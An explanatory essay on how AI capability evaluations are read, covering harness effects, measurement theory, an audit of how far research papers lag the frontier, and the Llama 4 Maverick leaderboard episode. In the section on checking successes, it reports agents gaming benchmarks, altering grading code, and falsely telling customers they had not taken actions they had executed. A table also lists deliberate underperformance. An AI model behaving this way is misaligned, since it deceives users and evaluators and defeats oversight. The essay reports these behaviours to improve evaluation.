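# Choosing representative AI systems when assessing progress in AI capability

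## What an AI test measures, and what the tested system stands for

Capability evaluation means testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems to find out what they can do. An evaluator gives a system a set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or conversations with a pretend customer, and scores the results. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. Companies rely on benchmark scores when they decide what to release or buy, and people cite them in much of the public argument about AI progress.

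Each AI test score comes from one system, with particular settings and tools, on a particular date, but readers take it to represent something broader. The score can be accurate for that system and still mislead about AI as a whole, just as an accurate poll of one town can mislead about the country.

The claim "AI cannot handle refund requests" cannot be checked until someone specifies the model, its settings and tools, the customers it serves, and the date. Without those details, people who disagree about the claim can each point to an honest test in their favour.

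### The parts of a system

Suppose an online furniture shop has an assistant on its website that answers customers, looks up orders and pays refunds. The assistant is built on a *model*, which is the trained network without any added tools, instructions or surrounding software. Makers sell models in *tiers*, from small and cheap to large and costly, and the shop may well have picked a small one, since it pays for every message. The *frontier model* is the most capable one publicly available at a given date, by a stated measure. A product name can point to different versions over time, whereas a *snapshot* is one fixed, dated version. If the shop ran its tests in March and the name moved to a new snapshot in June, the March results describe a model that its customers no longer use.

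To look up an order, the model needs a *harness* (often called a scaffold), the software that passes tasks to the model, manages its memory and tools, and carries out its actions. *MedicalHarness* (2026) reduces the harness to three decisions: what the model sees, how its actions take effect, and when the episode ends. In the shop, the harness gives the model the returns policy and the customer's message, forwards its lookups to the order database, and closes the chat after, say, twenty steps. *Reasoning effort* is a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. A *system* consists of the model, its settings, instructions, tools and memory, and its *safeguards* (training, filters or checks meant to stop it from doing what it should not). A *deployment* is a system put to a particular use, with particular users and rules. Here the users are the shop's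 customers, and one rule might be that a person must approve any refund above €100.

*Capability* means what a model can do under suitable conditions, not just what it did on one occasion. *Elicitation* is the work of finding prompts, tools, settings or extra training that bring a capability out. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government-backed evaluators, says that evaluators who want to know typical performance, rather than the highest possible score, still have to elicit, up to the level that matches their question.

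*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) measured how much the harness matters in an experiment similar to the furniture shop example. It tested four open-weight models (whose trained weights anyone can download), each in five harnesses, on 156 customer cases at a simulated retail bank, for a total of 3,120 episodes. A program scored every episode from the actions that the assistant had executed. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of the same model reviewed each action, and 82.1% when it could reach the bank's policy only through a search tool. This difference moved it from first place among the four models to last. For another model, deepseek-v4.1-flash, the choice of harness made no detectable difference. The test of whether harness effects differ between models fell slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07),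 so the pattern is only suggestive.

Some failures persisted across all five harnesses. In each one, the assistant failed 29% to 33% of the cases about a 14-day withdrawal window, which required it to count days. That looks like a real weakness, but Huyut had switched reasoning off throughout and notes that reasoning models may close the gap. For now, the finding applies only to these models with reasoning off.

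Other measurements differ on how much the harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% on a benchmark of software tasks under a standardised harness and at 55.4% under Claude Code, the coding harness made by the model's developer. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) pooled many benchmarks in one regression and found that the spread between models was about five times the spread between harnesses (0.451 against 0.087 in raw score). These results conflict less than they appear to, because the regression gives each harness a single average effect, and a harness that helps one model and hurts another can average out to almost nothing. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models under the same two harnesses on scientific work and found such a mixture, with neither harness consistently ahead.

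All these figures call for caution. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that published comparisons often rest on single runs, so ordinary variation between runs can be mistaken for an effect of the harness. It also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so such comparisons partly measure how carefully someone connected the two.

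### Three questions that need different samples

People who ask whether AI can handle refunds may want to know what the best available system can do, what most people's systems do, or whether one product is fit for its job.

To find out what the best available system can do, an evaluator needs the strongest current models and a serious effort to elicit each one's best performance. One success is enough to answer the question, so the test can omit mediocre models but may be invalid if it omits the strongest. To find out what most people's systems do, the evaluator needs usage data (which products, tiers and default settings people use) and an average weighted by use. The frontier model has little effect on that average if few people pay for it. To find out whether a product is fit for a job, the evaluator needs to test that product exactly as it runs, with customers like the real ones and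 a stated tolerance for errors. NAAIMES similarly recommends that tests of customer-facing applications use prompts, interaction styles and task difficulty that approximate real use.

An invented example shows how far the answers can differ. It uses one snapshot and 200 past refund requests for which the shop knows the right outcome.

- An evaluator gives the model the full returns policy, a date calculator and high reasoning effort. It gets 190 right, or 95%.
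- Most small shops, let us say, run the same snapshot inside a cheap help-desk package with low reasoning effort and only a keyword search for the policy. It gets 150 right, or 75%.
- The furniture shop's own assistant, with customers who sometimes argue back, gets 180 right, or 90%. But 12 of its 20 errors are refunds that it should not have paid, and the shop can tolerate two.

AI can handle 95% of refund requests, while the assistants that shops actually use handle about 75%. One particular shop should not let its assistant pay refunds unsupervised, even though that assistant does better than the typical one. All three statements are correct, and the same trained network, with identical weights, is behind them all.

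Reliability is a second source of the gap between "can do" and "fit for the job". *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes it from capability using a hypothetical model that attempts each of ten tasks four times. If the model solves the same nine tasks on every attempt, its ceiling (tasks solved at least once) and its floor (tasks solved every time) are both 90%. If it solves each of those nine on only some attempts, the ceiling stays at 90% but the floor drops to zero. It is still as capable, in that it can solve the same tasks, but it is too unreliable to work a shop's till.

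The US standards agency NIST makes a similar separation in one of its evaluation plans, which uses model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming to look for harmful outcomes, and field testing to see what happens when people use the system in regular conditions. Published scores are rarely separated this way. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that readers treat the same number as a property of the model, a sign of the field's progress, and a guide to deployment, which are incompatible readings.

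### Why capability has to be inferred

In each run of a test, an evaluator observes the words given to the system, the actions it takes, and whether a grader marks them right or wrong. The evaluator must infer the system's capability from these observations. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, that inferring capability from marks always presupposes a theory of what being capable means, and that most evaluators never state theirs.

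The default is classical test theory, which comes from the testing of people. It treats an observed score $\phi$ as a true score $\theta$ plus random error:

$$\phi = \theta + \epsilon$$

The errors average zero and are unrelated to ability. On this theory, capability is the average percentage correct, and each question counts the same. In item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams, the chance of a correct answer also depends on the question. In its one-ability form, the chance of answering question $i$ correctly is $\sigma(a_i\theta - b_i)$, where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and $\sigma$ is a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Jo and Wilson applied both theories to seven open models on eight tasks. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks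 but a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that task's questions were easier.

Their deeper worry is that neither theory suits AI as it stands, because the errors are not random. Wording, settings and context push scores in a consistent direction. They therefore write the score on question $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

where $s$ is the effect of the phrasing, $r$ that of settings such as sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words), and $g$ that of the surrounding context. More questions shrink the influence of $\epsilon$, but they do nothing about a setting or a context that all the questions share. If the shop tests 2,000 refund requests instead of 200, with the order lookup broken in both cases, it gets a more precise wrong answer.

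Jo and Wilson argue that even a quick benchmark comparison commits its user to a view about which variation counts as noise. One could object that benchmarks are engineers' tools for quick comparison and need no theory. This objection has some force when an engineer compares two drafts of a model under one setup, because a shift that affects both drafts equally cancels out. It is much weaker when someone quotes the score as a fact about what AI can do.

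Whether $\theta$ should be a property of the model or of the whole system depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) proposes that evaluators treat the deployed configuration as the unit of analysis. Its evidence includes a benchmark of factual questions on which giving GPT-4 retrieved documents raised its accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0%. Lin is surely right in the case of a shop deciding about refunds. But someone who wants to know what a model could do in a better harness is asking about a configuration that may not exist yet. For that person, the model is still a sensible object of study, though it can only be studied through some system.

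The linguist Roni Katzir, quoted in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), denies that the distinction between competence and performance makes sense for language models: "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault." Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, defend the distinction. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely behaviour meets it in a given test. One of their examples is a small experimental model that fills in a blank wrongly after a few internal processing steps and correctly after more, with nothing else altered. On Katzir's view, the model's competence would have to change with the number of steps.

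The distinction can be hard to apply, as a dispute over letter puzzles shows. Language models matched or beat average human performance on analogies such as "ABC becomes ABE, so MNO becomes what?", but did worse when Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues, who had run the earlier tests, answered that the scrambled version requires counting letter positions, which the models do badly without a programming tool. Their reply is reasonable because it can be checked by giving the models the tool and running the puzzles again. Without such a check, a defender could blame every failure on something other than the ability being tested, and no result would count against a model.

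### What a success shows, and what a failure shows

A genuine success proves that the system can do the task. A failure proves much less, because a missing capability is only one of several possible causes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that passing a single test does not establish a capacity and that failing it does not prove the capacity absent, but this concerns general capacities. One correctly handled refund shows that an assistant can handle that refund, even though it does not show that the assistant understands the returns policy.

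Another of Jo and Wilson's theories gives rough numbers for the asymmetry. It assigns each question a *slip* probability $s$, the chance of failing despite having the skills, and a *guess* probability $g$, the chance of succeeding without them. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds that the system has the skills by $(1-s)/g$, and a failure multiplies them by $s/(1-g)$. Suppose the task is to compute an odd refund to the cent, so that $g$ is one in a thousand, and suppose $s$ is 30%. A success multiplies the odds by 700, while a failure only cuts them to about 30% of what they were. If the order lookup is broken, so that even a capable model slips 90% of the time, a failure cuts the odds only to about 90% of what they were, and the evaluator learns almost nothing from it. The asymmetry disappears with a yes-or-no question, where $g$ is 50%. At a slip rate of 30%, a success then multiplies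 the odds by only 1.4, and a failure by 0.6.

Repeating a test helps up to a point. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the rule that after 128 attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/128, or 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Whether 2.3% amounts to a capability depends on the definition. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability if the chance of a correct answer on a single try exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. That definition suits someone who can check answers automatically and keep only the good one, but it is useless to a shop whose customer gets the first answer. Repeated runs also can't reveal a cause of failure that all the runs share, such as the broken order lookup.

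Successes also need checking, because the argument above holds only for genuine ones. Luck is the mildest problem. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that some agents (systems that act in a series of steps, using tools) raised their scores on a web-research benchmark by guessing from common patterns instead of searching. A model may also have memorised the answers if the benchmark's questions were in its training data. The same project found that an agent supplied with a customer-service benchmark had actual test examples in its instructions. Some systems cheat by looking up solutions online or altering the code that grades them. A grader can also mistake a failure for a success by checking only the conversation. In 26% of the episodes in Huyut's bank where the assistant broke a rule, it told the customer that it had not taken the action it had just executed, so a grader who read only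 the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

Telling these cases apart usually means reading the logs, the step-by-step records of each run. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the logs of 13 models, up to the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on a test that simulates an airline's customer-service desk. They found mistakes in 25 of the 50 tasks: database or grading errors, ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer, or answer keys that contradicted the airline's own policy. With those tasks removed, the average share of tasks that an agent passed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that the agents had passed under 2% of the faulty tasks that reliably, so that half of the test measured almost nothing but its own defects. The average agent still fell short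 of five out of five on 60% of the remaining tasks, which bad answer keys cannot explain.

The table lists causes of failure other than lack of capability, drawn mainly from Kirgis and colleagues and from NAAIMES. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has its own procedure for sorting failures. Each row gives a possible cause to check, and if the failure persists after the check, a lack of capability becomes a more likely explanation. A cause from the table does not excuse every failure. If a customer talks the assistant into a wrong refund, we learn little about the best available system but a good deal about whether this product is fit for its job.

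| Cause | In the shop's assistant | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Old snapshot or low tier | The shop tests last year's cheapest model | Rerun with the current frontier model |
| Too little reasoning effort or time | The chat closes before the model has worked out the amount | Raise the limits and see whether the score climbs |
| Missing or broken tools | The order lookup returns an error | Read the logs; Kirgis and colleagues cite tests where tool errors accounted for upwards of half of failed tasks |
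| Conflicting instructions | The harness and the policy manual demand different reply formats | Read everything the model received |
| Faulty task or grading | The answer key contradicts the returns policy | Have a person solve the failed tasks |
| Refusal | A safeguard blocks a question about a set of kitchen knives | Count refusals separately from wrong answers |
| Degraded serving | The hosting company runs a compressed copy of the model | Compare with the maker's published scores, as NAAIMES advises |
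| Deliberate underperformance | The model's written reasoning mentions scoring low on purpose | Read the reasoning as well as the answers |
| Users, including adversarial input (messages chosen to make the system fail) | A customer leaves out the order number, or argues for an exception | Repeat with scripted, cooperative customers |
| Chance | The assistant gets the same request right four times out of five | Run each task several times |

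## Published studies that test older models: the Frontier Lag audit

Most papers name the model they tested, so readers can often check whether a published failure came from an old or low-tier model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) did this for thousands of academic papers that apply language models to medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They compared each paper's model with the best one available at the time of testing. They also recorded which settings the paper reported and whether the conclusion in its abstract was about the tested model or AI in general.

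The Frontier Lag audit searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, for terms such as "large language model" and "ChatGPT", and found 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026. Of these, 18,574 qualified, mainly by testing a named model on an applied task and reporting a numerical result. Many of them fell into an "other" category outside the five fields. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers for which the audit obtained readable copies. The two authors labelled a sample by hand to check the extraction.

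### How the audit measures the gap

The audit needs a common scale because most of the models were never run on the same tests. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compiles the index from nearly 40 benchmarks, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. The method estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, much as item response theory does, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

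Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single ECI value means little, but the difference between two values shows how far apart two models are. As Epoch AI explains, a model's value can also shift slightly when new results arrive for other models. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore froze a copy of the index in April 2026, and computed for each paper

$$\text{gap} = \text{ECI}(\text{best model available on the test date}) - \text{ECI}(\text{best model in the paper})$$

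If a paper tested several models, the audit counts only the strongest, which favors the paper. The audit uses the test date given in the paper. If there is none, it assumes the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

Suppose a paper appears on 1 November 2025, reports tests of OpenAI's o1-mini, and gives no test date. The rule puts the tests on 5 May 2025, when the best model was OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April. Epoch AI lists o3 at 147.06 and o1-mini at 136.64 (the frozen copy may differ slightly), so the gap is 10.42 points. If the team actually ran its tests on 10 January 2025, the best model was then o1, at 142.67, and the gap was 6.03 points. In that case, the rule overstates the gap by 4.39 points.

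### What the audit found

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which Gringras and Salahshoor could compute one. (The abstract of the September 2026 revision still gives 10.85, a figure from an earlier version.) This is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap corresponds to roughly ten months of progress. The middle half of papers had gaps between 1.12 and 16.72 points, and 17% of papers had tested the best model available.

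The median ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education. It varied about as much by place of publication, from 2.91 for preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review, to 12.63 for journal articles.

The gap grew by 4.07 points a year because the models researchers tested improved only about two-thirds as fast as the frontier. The growth was uneven. The median gap fell from 12.63 points for papers from 2023 to 2.21 for 2024, then rose to 14.01 from 2025 on. The dip probably reflects GPT-4's unusually long lead. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 headed the index for about a year until February 2024, so a team could easily pick the best model in that period. The lead has since changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top is about seven weeks. Hardly any journal could review a paper in that time, so a rule that published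 studies must cover the current frontier model would exclude nearly all of them.

Using an old model does less harm if readers know about it, but 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about AI in general, and the odds of this rose by 23% a year. The 52.5% figure comes from machine labels corrected against 231 hand-labelled papers. Using only one coder's labels as the standard would change it to 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder. It also counts every general conclusion equally, even though testing ten current models from five makers gives a team some basis for a statement about language models, while testing one cheap model gives almost none.

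The full texts often lack the details a reader would need to correct for this. Only 18.4% gave the date of the tests. Among papers on models that can reason before answering, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether reasoning was on. Abstracts are short, which partly excuses the omission, but it is hard to excuse in full texts because the information fits in half a sentence. Just 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model. In response, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI.

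### Age, tier and unreported configuration

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the distance from the frontier into three components. A team that tests GPT-4o mini in 2026 is behind because the GPT-4o generation is old (age), because GPT-4o mini is a smaller model in that generation (tier), and perhaps because the team ran it without reasoning or tools (configuration). The ECI gap combines age and tier but excludes configuration, for which the audit records only whether papers report it.

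To isolate tier, the audit looked for papers whose model had a stronger sibling that was already public and had been released within 90 days of it. It found 4,014, with a median tier gap of 12.63 points. Every such pair has a positive gap by definition, so the analysis can show only how large the gaps are. The median is also sensitive to a single release date and to the choice of capability scale. In 2,588 of the papers, the pair is the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in the audit's data are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 is one day earlier, which puts the pair outside the window and lowers the median to 8.54. On another capability scale, from the firm Artificial Analysis, the median is zero.

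The configuration component has a different weakness, which is that a setting cannot be inferred from a paper's failure to report it. A team that does not mention reasoning may have left it off, turned it up, or used a product that sets it automatically. Readers cannot interpret the score without this information, but the score may still come from a well-elicited model.

The audit also counted papers that combined a gap of at least 12 points, at least one shortfall in elicitation or its reporting, and a general conclusion about AI with no human comparison. In the fields where one would expect a human comparison, 8.9% of papers met all three conditions. If either a general conclusion or a missing comparison is enough to meet the third condition, the share rises to 36.8%. On the strict reading, a critic who assumes that a typical paper has all of these problems will usually be wrong.

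### How the assumptions change the gap

The median of 10.45 depends on guesses about when the tests took place and which model authors meant by "ChatGPT". In the main estimate, "ChatGPT" without a version number counts as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, and this applies to the main model in 1,897 papers.

| Assumption | Papers | Median gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate: tests 180 days before publication, unless the paper gives a date | 12,668 | 10.45 |
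| Tests on the day of publication, unless the paper gives a date | 12,671 | 14.84 |
| Tests 365 days before publication, unless the paper gives a date | 12,649 | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state their test date | 746 | 3.52 |
| "ChatGPT" means the model that its users probably had at the time | 12,685 | 9.01 |
| Papers with a bare "ChatGPT" left out | 10,009 | 7.49 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best model that it then offered on any plan | 12,685 | 2.21 |

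The 746 papers that state their test date should be the most trustworthy, and their median gap, 3.52, is only a third of the main estimate. One possible reason is that researchers careful enough to record a date also choose newer models. Another is that researchers generally run their tests much earlier than 180 days before publication, so the audit compares many papers with frontier models that did not exist when the tests were run. Assuming a 365-day delay gives a median of 3.83, which fits the second explanation but does not prove it. Applying the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers would help to separate the two. If their median rose to around ten, the assumed date would explain the difference.

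The relevant date also depends on the reader's question. A reader judging whether the authors chose a weak model needs the gap on the day of the tests, which could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 10 points. A doctor reading the paper when it appears wants to know how the tested model compares with what she could use that day, and the closest figure in the table is 14.84 points.

Assuming that a bare mention of "ChatGPT" means GPT-3.5 Turbo tends to exaggerate the gap. Gringras and Salahshoor found 189 papers with a bare mention whose full text named a specific OpenAI model. GPT-3.5 Turbo was further behind the frontier than the named model in 119 of them, level with it in 70, and closer in none. The most generous reading, with a median of 2.21, surely understates the gap, because 46 of the 75 papers with tests after GPT-4o came out used an older model.

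Even human coders had difficulty identifying a paper's main model. The two coders' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.681, below the 0.80 that the registered plan required. The plan called for a halt at that point, but the work continued. When the models were chosen by hand, the median gap was 12.63 in a small sample of 181 papers, so this problem, at least, does not seem to have inflated the headline figure.

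The audit subtracts each model's score from the highest one available, so a median gap above zero means little. Gringras and Salahshoor themselves call this result nearly tautological. The gap's growth is more informative, and more robust than its size. The gap grew under every assumed delay, by 1.83 to 6.03 points a year. It also grew on the Artificial Analysis scale and on one built from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers.

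### Do older models explain negative findings?

Gringras and Salahshoor did not find that papers with negative conclusions about AI tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive conclusions did. They had predicted this difference in advance, since it would be expected if old models made research too pessimistic. After adjusting for field, year and journal, the gap between the tested models and the frontier was 0.29 points *smaller* in negative papers, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20). Negative papers did test models further behind the frontier than positive papers in 2024 and in journals, but they tested models closer to it among preprints and from 2025 on.

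This weakens the argument that critical studies can be dismissed as a group because their models are old. It does not show that any individual study's conclusion would hold for a newer model, since a paper on tax law and a paper on X-rays differ in much more than the models they tested. Finding that out requires running the same tasks on the newer model. Gringras and Salahshoor, who describe their audit as measuring "distance from the frontier, not distance from truth", did not re-run any of the studies.

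One illustration in the audit is easy to mistake for such a measurement. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, at maximum reasoning effort and in a good harness. It then applies nine downgrades, such as an older model, no tools and a simpler harness. Each downgrade $k$ keeps a fraction $G_k$ of the score, and the fractions multiply:

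$$80.8\% \times \prod_{k=1}^{9} G_k \approx 9.9\%, \qquad \prod_{k=1}^{9} G_k \approx 0.12$$

The 12% figure doesn't establish how much of AI's capability a typical paper captures, because it was calculated by multiplying nine fractions, one for each downgrade, and nobody tested a system with all nine. Only three of the fractions come from direct comparisons on this benchmark, all of them switches to an older model. The other six are estimates from the nearest published experiments, and the fraction for tools comes from a comparison between different makers' models. Multiplying the fractions also assumes that the downgrades act independently, but Gringras and Salahshoor note that more reasoning can make up for a missing harness feature.

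Small errors in the fractions also compound. Multiplying nine fractions of 95% leaves 63% of the score, while multiplying nine of 90% leaves 39%. Even a correct product would describe only the score on one coding benchmark, which is not a percentage of capability. The calculation does show how several modest handicaps could combine into a large one, and Gringras and Salahshoor present it only as an illustration of this.

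### Other audits of age and retirement

A model's age in days is a simpler measure than an index. It does not require judging how capable a model is, but it treats a flagship and its smaller version as equals if they came out on the same day. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, measured it for 40 papers and reports from the year to July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old at publication, with medians of 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. Fast publication did not always mean recent models. One article came out three days after its acceptance, but its newest model was already about 287 days old, and three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 had newest models between 455 and 722 days old. Iacono chose the 40 records for variety rather than at random, so the medians do not estimate the age of models in research generally.

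A far larger study covers only medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 records in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. For the 5,775 whose title or abstract named a model whose release could be dated, it measured the time from the newest model's release to the paper's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in mid-2026.

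Some of that rise would happen automatically, because a model with no further releases gets a quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of models, the average lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. Researchers' moves to newer models offset 56% of this automatic increase. This is consistent with the Frontier Lag audit, which found that researchers update their models, but too slowly to keep up. The two studies use different measures and different sets of papers, so neither replicates the other, but their agreement makes it less likely that the widening comes from the ECI or the 180-day rule.

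The lag was greatest in randomised trials, which medicine usually treats as its best evidence. Among studies that named a model, the median trial had tested one released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of model rather than the time that trials take. They found that 62% of trials, but only 16% of preprints, had tested a model family that its maker had stopped developing. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs.

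Their data do not settle this. Only 22 trials named a family still in development. More importantly, the measure assumes each study used the newest version of its model family available at publication, even if it used an older one. A trial that tested an early GPT-4 in 2023 therefore gets the same lag as a preprint that tested the last version of GPT-4, if both appeared in the same quarter. The measure could hardly detect a delay caused by slow trials. A team that began a trial with GPT-3.5 while it was current, and then took two years, also counts as having chosen a discontinued model.

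Retirement is a separate problem from age. Results on an old model may be out of date, but other people can check them or compare them with a newer model on the same tasks until the maker withdraws the old one. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, matched 5,242 medical papers with the retirement dates of the 50 models that the papers named most often. In 42% of 8,931 mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper was published or was due to be retired within two years. A third of the papers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after its withdrawal. GPT-4, the most studied model with nearly 2,500 papers, is due to be retired on 23 October 2026.

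### When an older model is the right one to test

Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* reports that Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, objected to an Oxford study of health advice because it had tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ when newer models were available. The objection is fair if the study is cited as evidence of what the best AI can do now. But there are several good reasons to test older models, and each supports a different kind of conclusion.

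Cost is the most ordinary reason. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, a frontier model at high reasoning effort can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token (the small unit of text that companies charge for) as a smaller or non-reasoning model from the same company. A test that costs a university group €200 on the small model might cost between €2,000 and €20,000 on the frontier model. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to compare the models tested in each paper with the best *affordable* model of the time, to show how much of the gap price might explain, but they dropped this analysis because they lacked past prices. Cost explains why a group tested a cheap model, but it doesn't justify generalising from that model to AI as a whole.

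Excluding everyone who can't pay for frontier models would leave most testing to the models' developers and a few rich laboratories. Julia Powles, a law professor quoted by Axios, argues that independent studies are needed because the only checks on AI development are internal to the companies.

A study is easier to reproduce if it uses a model with published weights, since a researcher can archive the exact version and run it again in ten years. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend such models for work that has to last, such as support for clinical guidelines. These models are sometimes weaker, which matters a great deal for a claim about the limit of current capability but hardly matters when studying how a method behaves or whether a result can be repeated.

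Many people use models well behind the frontier because those models are free, built into other software, or already approved by an employer. A study of typical use may therefore be right to test an older or smaller model if usage figures support the choice, whatever the size of the ECI gap.

In the blog post *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, Reiter, a researcher in natural language processing, sees little point in learning that one obsolete model beat another. But he thinks that when several obsolete models all fail in the same way, this may reveal a basic limitation of the technology. He uses the same Oxford study as his example, because all three of its models did worse when members of the public described the symptoms than when the models received the full case directly. He adds that anyone who claims a newer model does better has to produce data.

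Reiter is right about who has to produce the data, but three models from the same period can share a weakness because of their age. A failure that persists from one generation to the next is much better evidence of a lasting limitation, and researchers can find one only by testing old and new models on the same tasks. Results can change greatly between generations. Iacono cites OpenAI's own figures for SWE-bench Verified, 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, though the test setups also differed. Anyone who claimed in the GPT-4o period that language models fail at most software repairs would have had to withdraw the claim a generation later.

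Iacono suggests asking which part of a conclusion depends on having a current model. He expects rankings, accuracy figures and claims that AI cannot do something to age fastest, and findings about people, such as whether students trust a chatbot's answers, to last longer. He has not tested this classification, and findings about trust can also go out of date if trust depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. His audit suggests that researchers rarely check whether their results hold on newer models. In 35 of his 40 records, at least one tested model family had a successor by publication, but only three records clearly included a rerun on a newer model.

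## Llama 4 on LMArena: a ranked version that was not the released one

In April 2025, Meta promoted its new open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, with a score from a different version of it. People who downloaded Maverick got a current model, but not the version that had been scored.

The score came from LMArena, a public leaderboard that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and now goes by the name Arena. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also serves for ranking players in sports and games. It looks for the scores $R$ that best fit the recorded votes, given that

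$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

Two models with equal scores should each win half of their battles against each other, and a model with a 100-point lead should win 64%. The method accounts for the strength of the opponents, and it can compare two models that were never paired if battles with other models link them. The scores measure visitors' preferences. A visitor who asks about tax law may well vote for the wrong answer if it reads better.

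### The two versions of Maverick

Meta's announcement, which the software developer Willison reproduced on his blog, cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That rating put Llama 4 Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The released weights ranked 32nd when Arena tested them, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that this was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

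The words "experimental chat version" partly disclosed the difference. But they appeared in a sentence praising Maverick's performance for its cost, which encouraged readers to combine the released model's price with the experimental version's score.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder reports that this version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena's leaderboard has a style control option that adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting. With it switched on, the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth (an adjusted score of 1307), so these features explain little of the gap to 32nd place. The rest could come from a friendlier tone, better answers, or both, and we can't tell which from the ranks.

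A Meta spokesperson quoted in The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* called the ranked entry "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on services that were still adjusting their setups. That may explain some of the bad answers people got elsewhere, but it does not address the main complaint, since Meta had confirmed that the ranked model was a separate variant. In a statement on 8 April, reproduced in Willison (2025), Arena criticised Meta for not making the customisation clearer and promised new rules.

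Thirty-second place is not a reliable measure of Maverick's capability either. The same table had the older Qwen 2.5 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and The Decoder notes that score differences were often marginal. On the benchmark-based index that the Frontier Lag audit used, the released Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models when it came out, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The two lists contain different models, so the ranks are not directly comparable. Still, if the furniture shop had picked Maverick for its second place on Arena, it would have installed a model that Arena's visitors liked much less than the version that ranked second. Neither rank measures how well a model handles refunds.

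### Private testing and unequal data

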